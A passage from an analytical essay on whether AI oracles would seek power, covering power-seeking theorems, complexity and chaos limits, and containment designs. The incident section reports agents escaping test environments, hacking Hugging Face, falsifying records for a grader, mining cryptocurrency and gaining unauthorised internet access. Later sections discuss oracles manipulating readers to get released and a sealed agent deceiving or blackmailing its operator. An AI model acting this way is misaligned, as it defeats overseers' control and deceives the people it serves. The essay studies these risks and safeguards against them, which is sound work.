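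This argument doesn't depend on a shortage of computing, so it also applies to systems with unlimited computing. It requires an agent that plans over many cycles, can act on the equipment, and has no strong built-in tendency to favour the first explanation over the second. A trained system may also never come to pursue reward, as Turner argued. For oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend a fairly simple precaution, which is to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. An oracle that pursues only the current reward gains nothing from controlling its camera for the next thousand years, though it might still tamper with the camera once.

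### Instrumental goals and the power-seeking theorem

Steve Omohundro generalised the point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources unless its makers took special care, because these would help it win at chess. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis similarly holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including self-preservation, better thinking and more resources.

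Alex Turner and colleagues formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define a state's power as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded only for its final state. It can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 for being switched off and 0.75 for the best of the other three, so staying on gives the agent more power.

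If the four states all have different rewards, there are 24 possible ways to rank them. The agent prefers to be switched off only if that state has the highest reward, which is true in 6 of the rankings, so it stays on in the other 18. With 999 alternatives to being switched off instead of three, it would stay on in 99.9 per cent of rankings.

The theorem applies to more complicated environments if they have a suitable symmetry. The options that follow one choice must include a copy of the options that follow the other. Swapping rewards between the smaller set and its copy then turns a reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. "Most" reward functions favour the larger set in the sense that, for any reward function favouring the smaller set, at least as many of its rearranged versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

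This conclusion depends on counting the rearrangements equally, but developers don't assign rewards at random. If they always gave the highest reward to being switched off on request, the agent in the example would comply every time, however many alternatives it had. The 2021 theorem also covers only optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

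Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality. Their result requires only that changing a system's settings could redirect it towards many different outcomes. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), assume that training leaves a system with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, but doesn't determine which. Under that assumption, a system facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid being shut down. This fits the worry about oracles better, since nobody knows what goals training gave them, but it still relies on a guess about how goals vary when the training data doesn't settle them.

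### Objections from philosophers

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a rational agent's desires are picked at random. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its current desires, and those that keep more options open later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

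A small calculation shows how weak such a bias can be. An agent chooses among three actions. The first leads to one certain outcome, and each of the other two is a gamble with an even chance of two outcomes. The five outcomes are all different, with values drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The certain action is best 37 per cent of the time, and each gamble 32 per cent. Averaging two outcomes makes extreme values rarer, so a gamble is less often the best choice (and less often the worst). This bias is too small to justify predicting a catastrophe.

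Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence is likely to end in disaster. A defender of the claim can reply that resources keep options open, so the third bias favors acquiring them. That is plausible for money or computing time. But acquiring resources may also close off other options, for instance by starting a fight with their owners, and random desires alone don't determine which effect is larger.

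David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argues that the mathematics does not establish the danger. An agent counts as seeking power in the theorem if it avoids a dead end, but a catastrophe would require it to take power away from everybody else. A system can keep its options open by staying switched on for another minute, and most ways of gaining resources, such as asking or paying for them, leave other people no worse off. Thorstad also objects that counting reward functions is a poor way to predict which ones training will produce.

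This criticism of the theorem seems right, so defenders of the argument need further support for it. They usually appeal to scale. If a system gives no weight to people's interests and could overpower them at little risk, asking for resources has no advantage over taking them. The inequality above depends on risk in the same way. Whether a system is in that position depends on its objective and its abilities, which the theorem does not determine.

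### Incidents with AI agents

The best evidence that real systems take computing power or access nobody gave them comes from agents with tools for running programs and using networks. An oracle without such tools would have fewer opportunities to do this, so these cases are better evidence of what an oracle might want than of what it could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, between 26 June and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hack lasted several days. The agents were working on a security test in which some tasks were, by mistake, impossible to complete legitimately. More than 1,200 agents used the message board, and hundreds got out of their test environment. Some falsified records of their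 work because they expected an automated grader to inspect those records.

The tasks were impossible because of a human error, but the agents' response was too organised to be an error as well. They had almost no chance of succeeding honestly, which is when the inequality makes taking outside resources most attractive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in a later interview that the agents worked hard to get better internet access and often described it in their reasoning as generally useful to the group, without a specific plan for how it would help them cheat. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, but it doesn't show that the agents valued access for its own sake, since they wanted to pass the test and access might help.

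*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a stranger case from the training of the team's agent model, ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers at irregular intervals over several runs. The team traced the alerts to the model, which had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. This was neither part of its tasks nor needed to complete them. The developers called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using rewards to train an agent to use tools.

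"Side effect" describes the mining better than "instrumental" does, because mining used up computing power the model already had, and the report identifies no task that the proceeds would have helped with. While trying things out, the model may have stumbled on a pattern of commands familiar from its training text. To show that the model was mining in pursuit of a goal, the team would have had to change what mining led to and see whether the model stopped, as in the causal test for agents.

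OpenAI's case is harder to classify. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It then removed live internet access from frontier training and had its strongest models continually test the containment. These measures make sense whether the model was pursuing something or merely found a gap while doing its task. The incident shows that the containment failed, but a single event of this kind can't show which explanation is correct.

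Anthropic has measured how often its models show this kind of behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

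A rate that varies this much between models from one company is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable system will take whatever resources it can. It fits better with Omohundro's more careful claim that a drive is present unless somebody counteracts it. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

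## Systems with limited computing power

Every real computer is finite, so anyone who argues from exhaustive search has to show that the conclusion still holds for a machine that can't search everything. Critics of the case against oracles point out that some problems have no algorithm, others take too long to solve, chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead, and reasoning can't supply missing facts. These limits are real, but they don't automatically prevent harm, because a machine that can't solve every problem may still solve one that lets it do damage.

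### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. This limit applies even with unlimited computing power.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not methods that work for the programs people care about. The postal service's search avoided the problem by limiting each candidate to a fixed number of steps. A system can produce a plan that dries up a river or an answer that flatters a user without solving Turing's problem.

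The people inspecting an oracle face the same limit. Suppose they had a program that could determine whether any other program would ever do harm. They could give it a program that runs a harmless calculation and then does something harmful. That program does harm exactly when the calculation stops, so the inspectors would have solved Turing's problem, which is impossible. They can still certify some programs, especially those written to be easy to check.

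Some people find computability reassuring for a different reason. They argue that a machine can't think of anything a person couldn't, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation a machine can. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people don't have unlimited time or paper. An ant might come to understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, but no ant will ever have them.

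### The case that complexity will hold AI back

Other problems have algorithms whose running time grows very steeply. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through *n* cities. The best exact methods take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities.

The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a successor 100 per cent as intelligent.

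The figure also conflicts with Naam's assumptions. The team had intelligence 1 and built an AI of intelligence 2. A designer with twice the team's intelligence should therefore be able to build an AI √2 times as intelligent as the one the team built, which is 2.83. Later generations would reach 3.36 and then 3.67. Naam is right that growth under this rule slows down and stops if each generation gets the same time and hardware, but in this example it levels off at four times the original team's intelligence.

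Gwern thinks each step of the general argument is doubtful or false. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, so it can solve only small cases. On this view, the best agent will solve slightly larger cases than its rivals, for a slightly greater reward, and the long-term effects will be small.

Proofs of difficulty usually concern exact solutions to the worst possible case. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said that hard mathematical problems would always remain as work for people, and had named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Gwern points out that those games are hard in the same technical sense.

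Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. The returns from extra neurons surely diminish, but humans have still transformed the planet.

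This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity guarantees safety. It is a weaker argument that AI is dangerous, because not every advantage compounds as it does in a chess match, where the same contest repeats under fixed rules. Gwern concludes that we can learn little from complexity classes about what an AI could do, and that setting a useful limit would require a much more detailed analysis of how performance on real tasks depends on computing resources.

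Complexity can still slow a dangerous plan and make it easier to notice. Describing 28 electrons exactly on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than any computer could store. An oracle would therefore have to use approximations, as chemists do, and these are sometimes wrong. If a plan depended on an untested molecule, somebody would probably have to make it and try it several times. That takes months, and the people in the laboratory might ask what the molecule was for.

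### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Arguments from complexity often depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. In October 2026, AI systems overturned one of the best-known of these assumptions.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three named switches to be in the position specified for it. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. The fastest known algorithm in August 2026 took about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps, or 2<sup>0.386*n*</sup>, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would limit such improvements. It holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

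OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time, apart from a smaller factor, as

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

An algorithm like this runs in 2<sup>o(*n*)</sup> time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n* and eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed positive *c*. Anthropic published its own algorithm the next day. Its paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

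None of this makes 3-SAT easy. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 switches is still *n*. It falls to half of *n* at 2<sup>256</sup> switches, and drops below the old record's 0.386*n* only at about 2<sup>560</sup>. The actual algorithm is worse than this sketch. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own settings, that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input. Practical 3-SAT programs exploit patterns in ordinary problems and often solve cases with millions of variables. Fortnow expects that the new method will never beat them.

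Whether P equals NP is also still unknown. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP, which includes 3-SAT, is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Fortnow notes that the new result doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT uses too many extra variables. A similar speed-up for all of NP would need an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, and the new algorithm is far from that.

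The refutation removes support from every argument that assumed the hypothesis, though the conclusions of those arguments may still be true. It gives even more reason not to treat unproven hardness assumptions as settled. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed two other hardness conjectures. The reasons he gave were that many people had failed to find faster algorithms and his own opinion. Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) has now refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. One concerned the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The refutation reduces that time from *n*<sup>2</sup> to *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>, which saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

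People's failure to find an algorithm may reflect their own limits as well as the difficulty of the problem, so it is weakest as evidence about what a system better than people at finding algorithms could do. But the surprises so far have been enormous in theory and made almost no practical difference, so they don't show that such a system would find a useful shortcut.

AI has also added to the proved limits on computation. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that the permanent, a function of a grid of numbers, has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size. He had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97 to 95 per cent after October's refutation, and he raised it to 96 after these proofs. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes an OpenAI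 proof that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for multiplying matrices with arithmetic circuits. No oracle can get round these theorems, but it could still recommend a harmful irrigation plan.

Even a fast, practical algorithm for all of NP would not change the objective. It would find any answer that a quick checker accepts, so with a flawed checker it would act much like the postal service's exhaustive search. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow asks what anyone could do with such an algorithm, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. If the answer is "not much", complexity limits current systems less than is commonly thought.

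### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

where λ is the rate of growth. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then adds about 20 days, and the next 20 days require another thousandfold improvement. Computing power can't supply that precision.

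In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a low limit on how good any intelligence can become at some skills. After about ten days, for example, detailed weather simulations do worse than guesses based on the local historical climate. They suggest that parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for similar reasons, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They allow that intelligence may still be useful, since it may be possible to predict averages.

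Readers replied that people cope with chaos by steering. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without computing its whole path. Another reader pointed out that an oracle could offer plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

Steering needs frequent feedback, however, and an oracle gets feedback only when somebody asks another question. Chaos is therefore a more serious obstacle to an oracle trying to direct events through a long series of yes-or-no answers than to an agent with cameras and robots. But chaos protects only against plans that need a precise outcome. Predicting that a river will run dry if all its water is taken doesn't require a forecast of next month's weather.

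### Missing data

An oracle that has polled 100 voters can't calculate its way to the accuracy of a poll of 10,000. Information theory gives the general rule. If *D* is the data and *f* is any computation on it, then

$$I(X; f(D)) \le I(X; D)$$

so processing the data can't increase the information it carries about the unknown quantity *X*. An oracle may get more out of old data than people do, and if it understood a disease well enough, it might need a much smaller drug trial. There is still a point at which somebody has to go and look.

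This limits what an oracle can do, and also what its designers can tell it, because data about what people value is limited too. Missing data is reassuring only when the oracle would need it for a harmful plan. If an oracle knows a lot about chemistry but little about its users' wishes, the gaps are in its objective, which makes premise 3 more likely to be true.

### Trained networks and maximisers

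Another objection is that a system could be powerful but would not maximise anything. AIXI chooses the best of all possible plans because its formula contains a "max" operation. A neural network produces outputs through patterns of computation that training has strengthened, and these may not amount to a search for the highest score. Language models before reinforcement learning are dynamical systems, which change step by step according to a rule. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that only a vanishingly small fraction of dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective, so developers should expect to work hard to get one that does.

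The counting argument is weaker than it seems. Systems that translate Finnish or prove theorems are also a tiny fraction of all dynamical systems, but training finds them because developers select for those abilities. Whether training also produces something like a maximiser depends on what developers reward. They currently reward success at long tasks, which favours systems that can keep pursuing a result.

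The objection does weaken the inference from exhaustive search to trained networks. The search was certain to return the fake address reader because it compared every program. A network that improves by small adjustments finds a loophole only if training rewards the behaviour leading up to it, or if the network already knows the trick. This protection is limited, since GPT-5 found one of the same tricks in the tests with impossible programming tasks.

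### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, who recalled Minsky's chess-playing machine, based a proposal on the view that capable AI needn't be a single maximiser. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argues that AI development produces services, such as translating a document or designing a component. He expects these services eventually to cover every task people want done, including developing new services. Each service has a bounded task and delivers its result using bounded time and resources, and no part of the arrangement needs a plan for the world.

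A town that wants a bridge might give one service an hour and a fixed set of processors to propose designs, and use another service to test the designs under load. People would choose among the results. A design service that developers train and score on one-hour jobs has little reason to acquire hardware for next year. Drexler also thinks strong optimisation can make such a service safer, because a system under pressure to do one job well has less capacity to spare for anything unrelated.

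This answers the claim that high capability *requires* an agent with unlimited ambitions. It doesn't answer the whole case against oracles, because a bounded task can still have a bad objective. The official in the farming district asked one question and got one plan, and the river still ran dry. Services can also combine in ways nobody intended, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did. And as Gwern argues, owners have commercial reasons to remove the people between one service and the next.

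### Random errors and systematic errors

If capable systems fail mostly at random, a dangerous oracle would look like faulty machinery. If they fail in the same direction every time, it would look more like a maximiser with the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They divide error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

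"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (picking a different option each time) rather than bias (picking the same wrong option every time). It ranges from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for entirely inconsistent ones.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about the models' own attitudes to safety. Most questions received at least 30 answers.

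Errors were less consistent on questions that models reasoned about for longer, and on programming tasks that took more actions. Longer reasoning is partly a sign of a harder question, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. Errors in the longer half were still clearly less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

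In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser descending towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

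Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when behaviour becomes less erratic in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, which gives an incoherence of 40 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 67 per cent, although both its bias and its variance are lower.

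The headline result is also weak evidence about the effect of giving a model more computing power. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more. With 320 answers per question from o4-mini, they found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. In the small model above, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 4 to 0.125 and leave the squared bias at 6, so only 2 per cent of the remaining error would be random. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its actions and try again. An oracle can generate as many answers as needed before it gives one, so the headline result is less reassuring about oracles than about agents.

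The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe their models' training objectives were not seriously wrong for these tasks. They add that if an objective is wrong, that error should account for most of the remaining error as models improve, because the other errors shrink. This supports premise 4. Variation in behaviour can also hide a constant aim, since a burglar who tries a different window each night is still trying to get in. This objection applies more to the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, than to the programming tasks, where they recorded which tests the code passed.

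Other evidence is mixed. In a survey that Hägele and colleagues reprint, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but the survey recorded impressions, not measurements. The paper also cites research showing that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, which would make it risky to use one model to check another. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, when the checker was faulty, more reasoning led to more use of the same shortcut. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, later training made a model follow its grader's supposed preferences much more consistently.

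The results are consistent if errors are mostly random when the objective is sound and the task is at the edge of a model's ability, and systematic errors grow when training rewards the wrong thing. If so, an oracle with a good objective would mostly fail by accident. More computing power wouldn't fix an oracle with a bad objective, because averaging removes only random errors.

### How much computing each premise needs

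- *Unlimited computing power.* No premise needs it in its ordinary form. Only a stronger version of premise 4 does, in which the search is certain to find every loophole because it tries every option. Seizing hardware, under premise 5, makes sense only if computing is limited.
- *A large advantage over people.* Premise 6 needs this if the oracle is to cause a catastrophe against people's resistance, though not if they willingly carry out an irreversible plan. Premise 5 needs it for steering events through many answers, or for taking over computers and keeping them.
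- *Neither.* Premises 1 and 2 apply to any system that solves new problems, and premise 3 to any objective that people have to specify from incomplete knowledge. Premise 4 needs neither as a tendency, since present models already exploit faulty tests. Nor does premise 5 when a forecast fulfils itself or people follow a bad plan.

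## Oracles trained to have no stake in the outcome

A useful oracle will always influence the people who consult it, but its designers may be able to remove its incentive to steer them. Several proposals try to do this while keeping the predictions accurate, but each makes the oracle less useful in some way.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one answer it could print would persuade its readers to release it, after which it would collect the maximum reward. If its reward arrives after people have read the answer, an oracle that maximises reward will print the answer that gets it released.

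Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer removes this motive, but it also removes any motive to answer well. Their *counterfactual oracle* solves this with occasional erasures. Once the oracle has answered, a random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. In all other cases the oracle gets zero, the session ends, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

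$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where *F* is the quantity people asked about, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A simple one is −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose a city asks how long the delay on its main bridge will be on Friday, and the chance of an erasure is 1 per cent. If nobody reads a forecast, the delay will be 30 minutes with probability 0.7 and 10 minutes with probability 0.3, an average of 24. After an erasure, the answer 24 has an expected score of −84, while 30 has −120. Multiplied by the 1 per cent chance, these give expected rewards of −0.84 and −1.20, so the oracle answers 24. A message written to persuade the city to release the oracle would earn nothing extra. In 99 per cent of cases the session ends before anyone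 reads the message, and in the other 1 per cent nobody reads it and the automatic system scores it as a bad forecast.

The argument assumes that the oracle pursues only the current session's reward and can't tamper with the automatic system or the random device. With the scoring rule above, every erasure lowers the oracle's reward, so it would prevent erasures if it could. Adding a large constant to the score would instead give it an incentive to cause more of them. The design also removes only one incentive. If training gave the oracle some goal other than reward, as Turner thinks it might, giving zero reward for answers that people read would offer no protection.

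The best answer under this rule is the one that would be correct if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors react to forecasts. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the answers that investors read. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the correct answer under the rule was 6, but the profit was 7.8 after investors read it. The researchers had chosen a reaction that always made actual profits 30 per cent higher than a perfectly trained oracle's forecast when investors read it.

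People can ask only questions that an automatic system can settle without anyone seeing the oracle's answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. If a ministry would build an irrigation scheme only after an encouraging forecast, it won't build the scheme when the forecast is erased, so the oracle learns nothing from those cases about how the scheme would turn out. Feedback is also scarce. If answers are erased in 1 per cent of sessions, it takes about 100,000 sessions to get 1,000 scored ones, though one session can contain many questions.

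Answers can be as long as people like, because the oracle has no reason to hide anything in them. To have it choose from an enormous list, people can ask it to name the most likely outcome and give its probability *o*. One suitable score is 2*oX* − *o*<sup>2</sup>, where *X* is 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the oracle names an outcome with a 60 per cent chance and reports 0.6, its expected score is 0.36, whereas the highest expected score for naming an outcome with a 30 per cent chance is 0.09.

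When an oracle's answer is erased, people will be tempted to put the question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. If the first oracle predicts that they will do it, its forecast will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may influence the outcome. People wanted a forecast for a world in which neither answer has any effect.

### A short list of safe answers

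People can read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle*, but it must choose each answer from a short list. Its designers include only answers that they know, or strongly believe, won't lead to the oracle's release. They might do this by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

Suppose the list contains 11 companies, and investors want to know whose shares will do best next week. If the oracle names the company that finishes in place *r*, its reward is (11 − *r*)/10, so it earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst. As with yes-or-no answers, this one reward must be the oracle's only goal.

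If an oracle forecasts which company's shares will rise most, investors who read the answer might buy those shares and make the forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where naming any company would push it to the top, because the oracle's choice then determines which company comes first.

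The design can handle some questions that have no obvious right answer even in hindsight. A foundation deciding which research project to support could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random. It would then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement was subjective.

The main drawback is that each answer contains little information. Choosing from a list of 32 answers provides five bits, but a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten. Splitting the question between two oracles brings back the danger that their answers could be harmless separately but harmful together, since the designers have checked the 32 possible halves but not the 1,024 combinations. Determining the first oracle's reward before starting the second prevents this, but only if people can verify half an answer on its own.

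In this design, a "safe" answer is only one that won't free the oracle. "Build the dam" could be on the list and still be terrible advice. No one can reliably estimate how short a dangerous message can be, so cautious designers would have to keep the list very small.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, allow long conversations but confine their effects to a sealed room until the episode ends. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in the room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is closed. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent maximises reward only within the current episode.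 Those rewards are final before the operator can act outside the room, so power over the outside world can't increase them.

One loophole remains, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number the operator types, or whatever number ends up in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit all its experience. Under the second, the agent could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory.

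Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour the first explanation by penalising models that need a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. Each model is a program. A model that uses ℓ memory cells during the episode starts with a weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. The harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed and update it between episodes. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

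Their safety theorem concerns the limit. The agent always plans with whichever model it considers most probable. They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode onwards, the agent's model is always benign}\big) = 1$$

A severe enough penalty therefore brings the probability that the agent eventually stops having ambitions outside the room arbitrarily close to 1. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. As evidence for the last assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simple simulated tasks, those for larger environments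 used more memory. This supports the general idea but is weak evidence about a model of a room and the planet outside it.

A companion theorem on ability establishes that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn and falls towards zero over time. In the discussion below the 2019 post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained why the agent doesn't explore by itself. The exploration methods he had considered were driven by insatiable curiosity, so an agent using them would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this wasn't a hidden way to earn reward.

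### Whether the sealed agent could compete

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano objected that the design may be uncompetitive, meaning that it does too little useful work for the computing it requires. The agent evaluates every possible sequence of actions in an episode, so an episode with only 100 yes-or-no actions requires about 10<sup>30</sup> evaluations. Christiano doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of 10<sup>30</sup> people, who could carry out the same search by hand and would probably find a better method.

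Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with something more efficient, such as the tree search that game-playing programs use. He acknowledged that any such change needs its own safety check. He also expected the agent to far outperform people because it would learn nearly everything it could from its observations.

Christiano considered another drawback more important. The operator decides the reward before leaving the room, so the agent learns to give answers that look good to the operator, whether or not they are good. Someone who relied on the agent while other people used less restricted AI advisers would quickly fall behind. Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of a patient who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent says no, because the episode and its rewards end if the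 patient leaves for the hospital.

Cohen and colleagues think people can correct such deception by trial and error, provided the agent has no goals outside the room. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, the operator can ask in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal, and so become a better judge. The researchers also consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. But the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

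These replies assume that mistakes are reversible, but the patient in Wei Dai's example may not get a second episode. The theorem has a similar weakness, since it allows any number of dangerous episodes before the agent settles on a benign model. Christiano pointed out that safety in the limit is easier to prove than it looks if you assume that nothing irreversible happens first. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for this early period. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

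### A predictor that doesn't pursue reward

Armstrong, O'Rourke and Cohen's group all begin with a system that pursues reward and arrange its rewards so that influence brings it no extra reward. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a system that pursues nothing. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is true.

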